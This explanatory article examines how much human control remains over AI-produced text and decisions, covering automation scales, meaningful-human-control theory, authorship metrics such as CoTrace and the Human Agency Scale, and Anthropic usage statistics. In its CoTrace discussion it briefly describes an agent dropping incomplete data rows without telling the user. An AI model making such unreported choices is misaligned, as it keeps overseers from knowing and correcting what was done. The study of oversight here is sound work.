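# How much human control over outputs remains as AI automates creative and decision-making tasks

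## What counts as human control over something AI made?

Human control over AI output is the extent to which people, rather than software, make the choices that determine a text, image, computer program or decision. Engineers were studying the question in the 1970s, when they put computers between human operators and the machines they steered remotely. Philosophers and lawyers took it up in the 2010s because of weapons that can pick their own targets. It is now an everyday question because chatbots draft articles and scoring software recommends who should get a loan.

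A finished piece of work results from many separate choices, so asking whether a person or the AI made it rarely gets a useful answer. Two invented cases show how those choices are split between person and AI. In the first, a freelance writer uses a chatbot to draft a magazine article about why public swimming pools are closing. In the second, a baker applies for a bank loan to buy an oven, and a statistical model scores the application.

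| Choice | Magazine article | Loan application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | The editor wants a piece on pools, or software proposes topics from reader traffic | The bank's managers decide to lend to small firms and how much loss they will accept |
| Specification | The writer sets angle, length and sources; if the prompt is one line long, the chatbot fills in the rest | Analysts choose the data, the meaning of "default" and the cut-off score |
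| Generation | The chatbot writes the sentences, or the writer does some of them | The model computes a score; a loan officer could weigh the file instead |
| Selection | The writer picks one of several drafts, or takes the first | The officer chooses between yes, no and a smaller loan, or the cut-off settles it |
| Editing | The writer rewrites, or tells the chatbot to | The officer corrects a wrong income figure or changes the terms, or nobody does |
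| Approval | The editor signs off, or a script posts the piece | The officer signs, or the system sends the letter |

The two cases differ most in specification. The writer specifies the article while looking at the draft, whereas the bank's analysts did their part months ago, when they specified the model, and will never see the baker's file.

In an assisted workflow, a person makes some of the choices that shape the output and AI makes the rest. Most routes through the table are assisted workflows. In full automation, AI produces the output or decision and no person changes or approves it before it takes effect. For example, a publisher might write a script that picks a trending topic, sends it to the chatbot and posts the result overnight. This is full automation, even though somebody wrote the prompt and switched the script on, because people made choices only about the stream of articles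 as a whole and not about any individual article.

In the loan example, it is easy to lose track of where the software's part ends. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A 12% chance that the baker will default is a prediction. "Refuse" is a recommendation, refusing the loan is a decision, and sending the baker the letter is its execution. A bank can truthfully say that its model only predicts, even if a later rule in the same software refuses every applicant whose predicted chance of default is above 10%.

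Choices also differ in kind. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps). The study separates planning decisions, about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, from execution decisions about how to carry out a set goal, such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. The same split applies to the article, where the angle is planning and the wording is execution. It fits the loan less neatly, because a refusal that only executes a lending policy for the bank is the whole outcome for the baker.

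### The right to decide and the power to decide

Approval is an unreliable sign of human control, though it is where people usually look for it. A person who signs off on an output has formal control, which is the right to decide, approve or veto, whether or not they use it. Effective control is the degree to which a person's choices change the outcome.

The distinction comes partly from the economics of firms. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) asked when a boss who holds the right to decide loses real control to a subordinate. They argued that it depends on how much the boss knows. A boss can always overrule the subordinate, but one who knows little about the options may do worse by overruling than by going along.

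In their model the boss finds out what each project would pay with probability E, and the subordinate finds out with probability e. B is the boss's gain from the project the boss likes best. The parameter α, above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of that gain the boss can expect if the subordinate's favourite goes ahead instead. The boss's expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of finding out.

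The first term covers cases where the boss knows the facts and chooses accordingly. The second covers cases where only the subordinate knows them and the boss rubber-stamps the proposal. This is sensible because at least one project would bring a serious loss, and an uninformed boss cannot tell which. The subordinate therefore effectively decides with probability (1 − E)·e.

If scoring software takes the subordinate's place in Aghion and Tirole's model, e is 1 because the software always has a recommendation. If the loan officer has time to study only one file in five, E is 0.2, and the software decides the other four, even though the officer signs all five. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency, both present at a busy lending desk, among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates.

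The same arithmetic makes the override rate (the share of AI recommendations that a human reviewer changes or rejects) hard to interpret, because reviewers who study very different shares of the files can have the same rate. Suppose one officer studies a fifth of the files, disagrees with the software on one in ten of those, and accepts the rest. That officer overrides 2 recommendations in 100, the same as an officer who studies every file and disagrees on 2 in 100. If a faulty update then makes half the recommendations wrong, and both officers spot every error in the files they study, the first officer's override rate rises to 10 in 100 and the second's to 50 in 100.

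The analogy is imperfect because Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has interests of his own, such as perks, a career and an easier job, which software lacks. But the software's recommendations can still go against the bank's interests if, say, the developers trained it to predict missed payments in only the first year of a five-year loan.

A person can also have effective control without formal control. The analyst who chose the cut-off has no right to approve or refuse any applicant, but may well have influenced the baker's loan more than the officer who signs.

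### Levels and stages of automation

How much room the officer has depends partly on what the software does before and after the officer acts. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale for this in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people steer undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Thomas Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was a response to the popular view that a system was either automated or not, and that it was not meant as design guidance in the original report. The scale's wording varies between sources. The first eight levels below follow the version on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety site, and the last two follow the form in common use.

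| Level | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Suggests many ways to do the task |
| 3 | Ranks the alternatives |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Chooses and acts, and always informs the person |
| 8 | Chooses and acts, and informs the person only on request |
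| 9 | Chooses and acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Chooses and acts without regard to the person |

The "loop" terms roughly match this scale. At levels 1 to 5 a human is in the loop, meaning a person must act before the system's output takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Level 6 is the clearest case, and level 7 qualifies only if the person can still stop or undo what the system has started. From level 8 up, the human is out of the loop because nobody is watching in time to intervene.

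The step from level 5 to level 6 looks small but is probably the most important one on the scale, because at level 6 a decision takes effect if the officer does nothing. If the officer goes to lunch, the baker waits at level 5 but gets a refusal at level 6. Nobody changed or approved that refusal, so it counts as full automation, even if the bank calls its process something else.

One weakness of the scale is that more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman (2020) objects to this, puts the two on separate axes and aims for high levels of both. The article shows that this is possible. A chatbot may write every sentence while the writer can still redirect any paragraph, compare versions and discard the whole text, so both automation and control are high. A clerk who copies figures by hand into a fixed form has neither.

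The scale also assigns a single level to a whole job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a job into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. At the bank, software might fetch the baker's credit history and compute the score with no human help, then recommend a refusal but leave the choice to the officer, which is level 4. Once the officer chooses, the software sends the letter. The job is highly automated at every stage except the choice, which is mostly manual.

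A magazine writer might interview pool managers in person, interpret the interviews and pick the angle, then give the notes to a chatbot to turn into 1,500 words. A second writer might ask the chatbot to research the subject and summarise it, then write every word by hand. The second writer could choose only from facts the chatbot had already selected, even though the article looks more like human work on the page. A loan officer who sees a score and a few stock reasons, but never the bank statements, is in the same position.

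### Tracking and tracing

Levels and stages describe who does what, but not whether anybody has the kind of control that would justify praise or blame. This was the worry in the weapons debate, where diplomats and campaigners asked for "meaningful human control" without an agreed account of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) supplied an account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They begin by arguing that a human's presence is not enough, since an operator who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on is in the loop but controls very little. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) makes the same point about supervisors of systems that run at a pace and scale no person can follow.

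The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person is morally responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on this theory by extending the process to include machines, and derive two necessary conditions for human control.

The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on them. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently, in the right way, if those facts or reasons had been different. Their example of failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies with great success, but did so by detecting snow in the background. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) contrasts tracking with ordinary control engineering, which looks at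 the causal link between controller and machine. Tracking depends on whether the machine's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons, however long the chain between them.

Suppose the baker's takings fell for six months because the council dug up the street. A credit manager would accept that as a reason to discount the dip. If the model receives only monthly totals and nobody can enter the explanation, the system fails the tracking condition, because it would have refused the loan with or without the roadworks. An officer who can add the explanation and change the result fixes this, since the condition applies to the people, software and interface together.

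The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. No one in that case meets both requirements, which leaves a gap in responsibility. The same gap can easily arise at a bank if the analyst knows that the model does badly with self-employed applicants but assumes the loan officer catches those cases, while the officer who signs the letter knows they are accountable but assumes the model is sound.

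Neither condition requires a person to decide each case. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, want a human to initiate every attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that the weapons of their day would fail the conditions without such a person, but hold that someone can in principle have control while distant from the attack in time and space. At the bank, a fully automated system for small loans could meet both conditions if a manager who understood it had restricted it to simple cases, while an officer who signs 200 refusals a day could fail them.

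The account does not specify whose reasons count. The bank's, the baker's and the legislator's may conflict, so two people can agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether it tracks the relevant reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and they accept that a system can be under meaningful control and do wrong. For example, a bank that deliberately overcharges desperate borrowers is in control. The tracing condition also looks weak, since one well-informed risk manager at head office would technically satisfy it even if no one in the branches understood the model.

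### Why a single percentage misleads

There are several ways to measure the human share of a work, but any that pools counts of choices into a single figure, such as 30% of an article, gives a result that depends on how finely the choices are listed. In the coding sessions that Anthropic studied, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. At those rates, in a session with 10 planning decisions and 90 execution decisions, the person made 7 of the first and 18 of the second, or 25% of the total. If the same execution work is listed as only 30 decisions, the person made 7 and 6 out of 40, or about 33%.

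Counting choices also gives each one the same weight. When the writer tells the chatbot to blame council budgets for the closures and leave out energy prices, that instruction shapes almost every paragraph, and a hundred later changes of wording will not undo it. When the bank lowers its cut-off from a 10% risk of default to 8%, it now rejects every applicant in between, including some whose files an officer has corrected line by line.

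Planning does not always matter more than execution, though. A coding agent following a sensible plan can still pick the wrong command and delete a database. If the chatbot writes "fraud" where the writer's notes had "overspending", and the editor approves the article without noticing, that word may matter more to the magazine than the article's subject, angle and length combined.

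## How can the human share of a piece of work be measured?

Researchers have measured the human share in several ways, and their results differ because they count different things. Some measure how much of a text's information came from the prompt. Others rate a whole session, count its individual decisions, or trace where its goals came from. Researchers can also score the software's design before anyone uses it.

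### Information

A language model, the kind of software behind a chatbot, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so it can also compute the probability of a finished text. In information theory, a text with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so less probable texts carry more information.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, compute the information in an output y twice, once without any prompt and once with the human input x. If the prompt makes the text much easier to predict, they credit the person with much of its information. The human share is

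[log p(y|x) − log p(y)] / [−log p(y)].

The human share is the fraction of a text's information that the prompt accounts for. If an article carries 1,000 bits of information without the prompt and 700 bits given the prompt, the prompt accounts for 300 bits and the human share is 30%. The model filled in the other 700 bits, which the prompt left open.

To test the formula, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 texts in each of four genres (paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems) and reduced each to a summary, a title and, except for the poems, a subject of a few words. They then had language models either polish the original or write a new text from one of the shorter versions. As expected, polished texts scored highest, followed by those written from summaries, titles and subjects, in that order. Human annotators also compared 1,500 pairs of texts, and the formula's ranking matched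 theirs for about 96% of the pairs.

That 96% is less impressive than it looks. Xie and colleagues used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 10 points. The annotators' instructions also defined human contribution as the share of information the person provided, so the annotators were in effect checking the formula against its own definition.

Because the measure is a share, it can also change when the person does nothing different. Xie and colleagues got lower scores when they asked for a longer text from the same title or raised the model's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random.

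Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, found a more serious problem, which is that random text in a prompt can raise the measured human share. They compared news articles that a model wrote from titles alone with articles it wrote when the prompt also contained eight random codes, such as PX-7A9-A11, and an instruction to include them. The codes raised the average measured share from 55% to 75%. In a smaller comparison, adding the codes raised the score more than replacing the title with a summary of the article did.

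This works because the formula weights each part of a text by how surprising it is. A random code is almost impossible to guess without the prompt and almost certain with it, so it gets nearly full credit. In an example from Amin and colleagues, the body of an article carries 400 units of information and scores 0.40, and the codes that follow it carry 100 units and score 0.95. The whole text scores 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51, so the meaningless codes raise the score by 0.11. Filtering out such codes would not solve this, because names, quotations and real measurements get credit in the same way.

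The score also depends on how much of the prompt the evaluator has. With one model, the same padded articles averaged 85% human when the evaluation included the full prompt and 15% when it left out the codes. A chatbot company with complete records and a teacher with only the visible request could reach opposite conclusions about the same text.

Amin and colleagues prove a limit on the accuracy of any method that uses only the transcript and the finished text. Suppose a person deserves 60% of the credit if they wrote the prompt themselves and none if they pasted it from another chatbot. Both cases can produce the same transcript, so a method that gives one answer will be wrong by at least 30 percentage points in one of them, however well it models language. Only evidence about the process, such as a revision history, can reduce this error.

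This is a worst case, and estimates could still be accurate on average where people usually write their own prompts. The padding was easy to notice, and the subtler wording changes that Amin and colleagues tried gained little or nothing. But a text can get the same kind of false credit even when nobody cheats, because templates and retrieved documents often end up in the recorded prompt.

Xie and colleagues have a second formula for when the prompt is missing. It estimates the least a person must have contributed by subtracting a fixed allowance per token from the information in the text. Unusual strings therefore raise the estimate. When Amin and colleagues appended their eight codes to finished articles, the average estimate rose from 36% to 68%.

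### Whole sessions and single decisions

A rater can instead judge a session as a whole. The best-known instrument for this, the five-level Human Agency Scale, was first used to rate tasks. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Future of Work with AI Agents* and asked 1,500 American workers how much collaboration with an AI system their own tasks would need. The meaning of the levels shifted when Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used the scale to label 249,834 conversations with the chatbot Claude.

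| Level | For a task (2025) | For a conversation (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H1 | AI handles all of it | AI acts alone |
| H2 | AI needs a little human input to do its best | The person gives minimal input |
| H3 | Person and AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone | Equal partnership |
| H4 | AI needs human input to succeed | The person leads and AI assists |
| H5 | AI cannot function without continuous human involvement | The person has complete control |

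In the 2025 version, H4 describes a limit on what AI can do, but in the 2026 version it describes how a person behaved. Because a person can lead a task that AI could have finished alone, the 2026 finding that 72% of the conversations were at H4 is not evidence that 72% of the tasks needed a person.

Even experts find the levels hard to apply. For the 2025 study, 52 AI specialists rated which level current systems made feasible for each task. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A single label also doesn't show changes within a session. If a writer dictates every point of the first half of an article and lets the chatbot improvise the second, H3 would be a fair average but wouldn't describe either half well.

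Decision attribution measures the human share of planning and execution separately. In its study of programming sessions, Anthropic used a language model to classify the decisions in each transcript. The model listed the meaningful decisions, marked each one as planning or execution, and assigned it to the user or to Claude. Anthropic then calculated the user's share of each kind of decision in each session. These shares averaged about 70% for planning and about 20% for execution.

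The list of decisions is the weak point, because someone has to define a "meaningful" decision and the classifier is more likely to find a choice that the user and Claude discussed than one that Claude made without comment. The method also credits each decision to only one side. If Claude proposes two database designs and the user picks one, a classifier could reasonably credit either the user or Claude.

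Anthropic also left out sessions in which a script sends Claude a single prompt and nobody follows up. Much of that use is automated, so people's share of the decisions across all use of the tool is probably lower than the averages.

### Tracing goals

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a tool for cases where one side makes a choice based on the other's idea. A language model first splits every message into small actions, such as requesting, suggesting or drafting, and labels each as shaping the goal, executing it or neither. It then breaks each goal into requirements, conditions that the result either meets or fails, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" for a day out in New York.

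Next, the model looks for earlier actions that influenced each requirement. An action that dealt with the requirement directly gets 4 or 5 points, and one that only helped bring it about gets 1 to 3. The program adds up the person's points and the AI's points, separately for shaping and executing.

Kim and colleagues ran CoTrace on 638 public logs of people using chatbots for programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI did 96–99% of the executing but only 11–26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the type of work. It rarely set the overall goal but introduced many of the specific requirements, and in data analysis it eventually introduced more of them than users did. Many of its additions to technical work were constraints and correctness checks that users seldom mention.

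The AI also influenced requirements that it never stated. Kim and colleagues examined 30 requirements introduced by users, and 18 followed a draft, plan or other material from the AI. A user who reads a draft itinerary and then asks for fewer museums has set that requirement, but might never have thought of it without the draft.

They also compared ordinary chatbots with agents, using logs from a separate research platform for the agents. The AI's share of requirements was much larger in the chats:

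| Task | Chatbots | Agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Academic writing | 33% | 5% |
| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Planning | 38% | 18% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals, but the figures may instead reflect that agents talk less. CoTrace counts only stated goals and requirements, so if an agent drops incomplete rows from a dataset without saying so, CoTrace doesn't count that choice as a requirement.

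Their simulation makes this reading more plausible. They had AI models play both user and assistant, and changed one rule, requiring the assistant to send a message before each tool use. The assistant's share of requirements rose from 24.5% to 42.9%. The rule may have led the assistant to propose more, but it also made the assistant state plans it would otherwise have carried out without mentioning them.

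The assistant's share of requirements also depends on how people write prompts. In another simulation, it rose from 31% to 70% when instructions made the simulated user vague about what it wanted. The number of requirements in a session had almost no correlation with the quality of the result.

Kim and colleagues then showed ten frequent AI users a CoTrace analysis of their own travel-planning sessions. The participants rated their own and the AI's contributions from 1 to 5 before and after seeing it. On average, their rating of their own part in the execution fell by 1.8 points, and their rating of the AI's part rose by 0.5. Their ratings of who had shaped the goals moved in both directions, with an average change of only +0.2 for themselves and −0.4 for the AI. One participant agreed with the finished plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions."

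Ten participants is a very small sample, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers on the screen may have biased the second ratings towards them. One participant, whom the tool had credited with none of the execution, also objected with good reason that "it doesn't see the cognitive work of choosing between the items."

People who accept the same analysis can disagree about how to act on it. Two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, used CoTrace to review how students had worked with a chatbot on an assignment. They found broadly similar patterns of use, but one gave a student 0 and the other left that student's mark at 100.

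### Reading autonomy from code

All of these measures need a finished text or a record of what happened. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, need only the program that runs the agent. They worked with AutoGen, a free toolkit for building agents, and rated applications as low, middle or high in autonomy on five attributes:

- the actions the agent can take, from conversation only to running any code
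- its environment, from restricted to open access to the internet and the user's machine
- how freely several agents can interact
- how often the agent consults a person
- how well people can observe what it does

Raters base most of their ratings on specific lines of code. For example, AutoGen has a setting for human input with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". An agent set to "always" asks for input after every step and is rated low in autonomy, while one set to "never" is rated high. Three researchers rated ten applications this way and put seven in the high category for human involvement. Their agreement was fairly good overall (0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) but poor for actions (0.30), because developers can add custom tools that are hard to classify.

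Inspecting code takes little effort and can flag a risky agent before anyone runs it. It mostly measures formal control, since a setting that requires approval cannot show whether the person reads what they approve. The setting can also be a misleading measure of formal control. An agent set to "always" may continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply, so silence counts as permission. An application can also include one agent that consults the user and several others that do not.

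### How far to trust AI classifiers

Three people could rate ten applications by hand, but hundreds of thousands of conversations are too many for people to read, and reading them would raise privacy problems. For the 2026 study that used the Human Agency Scale, Anthropic ran the analysis on its own servers and gave the outside researchers only aggregated results. The session labels, decision shares and CoTrace scores therefore all depend on language models, and the checks on those models vary considerably.

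Shao and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled ten public conversations for each attribute they wanted to measure. At first the classifier matched only 56% of their labels, so they rewrote its instructions until it matched them all. They do not report checking it against human labels on new conversations, so the 100% match mainly shows that they had fixed the errors they knew about. Even if the classifier labelled ten new conversations correctly, its error rate could still be about one in four.

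Anthropic compared its classifiers with automatic records of each session, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code. This supports the labels for type of work, but such records cannot show who made a decision. The number of actions Claude took per prompt gives some indirect support for the decision shares. It was about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions and about 8 when the user made most of the execution decisions. Anthropic's classifiers also agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, though both models may make the same mistakes. Anthropic warns that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct.

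CoTrace had the most thorough checks. One of its developers reviewed more than 500 extracted goals, requirements and influence labels and judged 92–97% of them correct, depending on the type. This review did not cover requirements that the tool missed. Kim and colleagues also added random errors to the labels. When they corrupted 30% of the labels, the main findings still held in at least 86% of the trials.

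Real errors may not be random, however. Most of the mistakes in the influence labels credited the wrong party, and the tool is meant to assign credit correctly. When Kim and colleagues replaced their usual model with a small one, Llama-3.1-8B, the small model found 2.7 times as many requirements and traced 77% of them to the AI, compared with 37% for the usual model. Larger models came closer to the original results.

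Simpler methods can be less reliable. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) covers studies of who later modifies code written by AI agents, and why. When language models labeled the reasons for changes, their labels agreed with human labels about as well as two people's labels agree with each other. Keyword rules did much worse, and only they led to the conclusion that people change code by the agent Devin for different reasons than they change human-written code.

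Signatures on commits, the saved changes to a program, are also incomplete evidence, though they look more reliable. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) counts a commit as human if it has no sign of an agent, but OpenAI's agent Codex marks fewer than 2% of its commits. The study therefore leaves Codex out of the comparison and treats its figures for the other agents as minimums.

### One session, several scores

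The freelance writer from the swimming-pool example asks a chatbot for a 300-word opening on why public pools are closing, and tells it to blame council budgets and leave out energy prices. The chatbot's draft starts with a caretaker locking the gates of a seaside pool. Below the draft, the chatbot suggests a comparison with library closures, and the writer asks for it as the ending. The chatbot revises the draft, and the writer uses the revised version unchanged. The scores below are invented, but follow the logic of each measure.

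| Measure | Score | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information, counting only the writer's messages as input | 20% human | The text carries 600 bits without them and 480 with them |
| Information, counting the whole chat as input | 85% human | The figure drops to 90 bits because the final text repeats most of the draft |
| Human Agency Scale | H4 or H2 | The writer gave the direction, but in only two short messages |
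| Decision attribution | 80% of planning, 0% of execution | The writer chose the subject, length and culprit and decided when to stop; the library ending was the chatbot's idea |
| CoTrace, simplified | 89% of goal-shaping, 0% of execution | The writer stated five requirements, worth 5 points each; the chatbot gets 3 points for prompting one of them |
| Code inspection | Low autonomy | The chatbot has no tools and waits for the writer after each reply |

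The caretaker scene accounts for much of the disagreement. It lowers the information score because it takes up several sentences that the writer's messages did little to predict. Decision attribution counts it as one execution decision among several, and it doesn't affect the goal-shaping score because nobody asked for it. The library ending raises a different problem, because decision attribution has to credit one side. If the credit went to the writer, the planning share would be 100%. CoTrace can divide the credit, but the 3 points are a judgement call.

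Selection counts for little under any of these measures. If the writer had asked for four drafts and picked the best, that choice would add at most 2 bits out of 600, since two yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of four options. Yet this kind of choice may be a good editor's main contribution, and Xie and colleagues themselves warn that selecting and editing can be a significant creative input.

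Effective control depends on what would have happened if the writer had chosen differently, and none of the scores measures that directly. Suppose this chatbot blames council budgets whenever anyone asks it about pool closures. The writer's instruction to blame them then changed nothing, but decision attribution and CoTrace still give the writer full credit for it. The information measure would give almost none, because the instruction barely makes the text easier to predict. The simplest way to check whether the instruction mattered would be to run the same request several times without it and see what the chatbot blames.

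## How much do people decide when they work with a chatbot?

People lead most of their conversations with Claude, as measured by the Human Agency Scale. Shao and colleagues (2026) classified 72% of these conversations as H4, where the person leads, and 18.2% as H1 or H2, where the AI acts alone or on minimal input. The remaining 10% or so covers equal partnership and complete human control.

Shao and colleagues at Stanford University studied a random sample of chats from April 25 to May 9, 2026, on the free and paid consumer versions of the chatbot. The sample leaves out the Anthropic agents Claude Code and Cowork. Anthropic says its contract let it review the findings only for user privacy, help with misuse, confidential information and accuracy.

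The 72% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the classifier's instructions mixed the two versions of the scale. They labelled H4 "human leads, AI assists" but defined it only by saying that the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". A chatbot can't suggest causes for a rash until somebody describes the rash, so a conversation may be rated H4 because the person had the facts, even if the chatbot made most of the choices.

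The range across tasks fits this reading:

| Task | Share of conversations at H1 or H2 |
| --- | --- |
| Making slide decks | 58.7% |
| Converting document formats | 53.3% |
| Making spreadsheets | 42.9% |
| Personal medical guidance | 4.9% |
| Troubleshooting consumer hardware | 4.2% |

Shao and colleagues attribute the high figures to clear requirements and mistakes that are easy to catch. They interpret the low figures as a sign of strong human control, which seems to overstate how much people decide. Someone who lists symptoms and follows the chatbot's advice has supplied the facts but left the choice of advice to the chatbot.

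But how much people decide also varies within the same kind of task. Nearly every kind had conversations at every level, and about four in ten slide-deck conversations were at H3 or above.

People usually start with a loose request. Their language averaged 2.74 on a 1-to-6 scale of precision. In 41% of conversations, they asked for the entire output in one go. If the magazine writer from the swimming-pool example works like this, the chatbot fills in most of the specification, and the writer's control depends on what happens after the first draft.

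### What people do with the output

Shao and colleagues graded the stakes of each task by how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage a mistake could do. The four levels were ephemeral (a private note), operational (a document for one's own team), consequential (a delicate email to a client) and high-stakes (a regulatory filing).

Among conversations with a task to grade, 44% were consequential and 12% high-stakes. About a third of all conversations had no such task, so these two groups make up roughly 37% of the whole sample. In its summary of the study, Anthropic states that over half of Claude conversations involve consequential tasks, without mentioning that the figure covers only conversations with a task to grade.

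People used the chatbot's output verbatim less often as the stakes rose, from 21% of ephemeral tasks to 13% of high-stakes ones. They reworked it in 46% of ephemeral tasks, 49% of operational ones and 60% of consequential ones, but only 52% of high-stakes ones. The share of users who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% for consequential tasks to 21% for high-stakes ones.

It is hard to tell whether this last shift is good. Shao and colleagues describe it in one place as close scrutiny and in another as a possible weakening of oversight where it matters most. High-stakes work was most common in legal and financial guidance. Many people who ask a chatbot about a contract probably couldn't redraft it themselves, so it is sensible for them to ask what a clause means. But the record stops before they sign, so it can't show whether the answer changed their decision.

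The record also excludes any editing outside the chat, such as later changes in a word processor, so Shao and colleagues point out that real verbatim use is probably lower than their figures. The reworking figures, however, can overstate how much users decide. A user who types "shorter" and then "friendlier" and pastes the result into an email can count as having reworked the text, although the chatbot chose every word.

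Users' corrections to the chatbot are better evidence of control, because they show people noticing a problem and trying to fix it. Shao and colleagues found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. The most common cause, in 42% of those cases, was that the model misread a vague request. Users took active steps in 78.7% of the conversations with friction, usually correcting the misunderstanding or supplying missing information.

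Some of these steps worked better than others. Friction was productive 81.5% of the time when users challenged the model's reasoning and 76.8% of the time when they corrected a factual error. Rewording the same request failed more often. A classifier judged what was productive and included cases where the user merely learned something, so these percentages don't measure how often the output improved. A mistake that neither the user nor the classifier noticed wouldn't count as friction.

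### Automation and augmentation since 2025

Anthropic's own series, the Anthropic Economic Index, goes back further. A Claude model sorts each sampled conversation into one of five patterns, which Anthropic then groups under two headings:

| Pattern | What happens | Heading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive | The user sets a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | The user automates a task and gives feedback as needed | Automation |
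| Learning | The user asks for information or explanations | Augmentation |
| Task iteration | The user and Claude work through a task together | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |

Anthropic's "automation" category is much broader than full automation. If a user asks a chatbot to translate a letter, then reads the translation and posts it, the workflow is assisted, because a person approved the output before it took effect. Anthropic would still classify the conversation as automation.

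The first report, as covered in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), put augmentation at 57% and automation at 43%. Later reports give slightly lower figures for the same data because a few conversations fit neither category. The last column of the table below covers the API, which businesses use to connect their own software to Claude.

| Data from | Chat: augmentation | Chat: automation | Chat: directive only | API: automation |
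| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% | |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% | About 75% |

The August figures were the first in which automation overtook augmentation. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, suggested that this was because better models needed fewer corrections, or because users had learned to trust them with whole tasks. Three months later, augmentation was ahead again. Anthropic (2026) suggested that new features such as memory and file creation may have caused the change, but thought the underlying trend was still towards automation. By February 2026, augmentation had risen slightly to 53%, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

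Some of this change may come from the model used to classify the data. When Appel and colleagues reran the August data with an older Claude model as the classifier, automation was 45% instead of 49%. That gap is as large as the fall in automation between August and November, and Anthropic also changed the classifier between those two reports. The earlier rise in directive use is better supported, since it also appeared with the older classifier and across many occupations.

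The API figures need even more careful interpretation because each record contains only one request and its reply, with no link to earlier ones. If a writer revises an article five times in an app built on Claude, the fifth request may look like a one-off command. The records also don't show whether anyone reads the reply before a customer receives it, so they can't establish whether the work is fully automated.

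In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that automation in the API data had "decreased sharply". The mix of traffic had changed, because Claude Code had by then become a large part of the API sample, and it splits programming work into many small requests. The decrease therefore doesn't show that businesses had put people back in charge.

All of these numbers come from one company. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that researchers complain AI companies release only the data they want others to see. The Stanford study partly addresses this complaint, since outsiders chose the questions and could publish unwelcome results. But they tested their questions on public chats that contain more casual and creative use than Claude's normal traffic. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions in the project worked well on the public chats but produced misleading categories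 on Claude's own traffic. Claude's users may also behave differently from users of other chatbots, which may attract different people and encourage different habits.

### Nearly half, or under a fifth?

In November 2025, Anthropic classed 45% of chats as automation. About six months later, Shao and colleagues found only 18.2% at the two AI-led levels of their scale. Users probably didn't change that much in between, since the augmentation share moved little from November to February, so most of the gap seems to come from differing definitions.

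Feedback loops account for 13 of the 45 percentage points that Anthropic classifies as automation. Anthropic's example is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. On the Human Agency Scale, that user could easily count as leading.

The other 32 points are directive conversations, and the two measures differ on how to classify those that start with a detailed brief. Suppose the magazine writer pastes in interview notes, an outline and a word limit, then accepts the first draft. The conversation is directive because there is hardly any back-and-forth. But the chatbot couldn't have written the article without the notes and outline, so the work could also be rated H4. If the writer had typed only "write something about pools closing", the AI would probably have counted as in charge under both measures.

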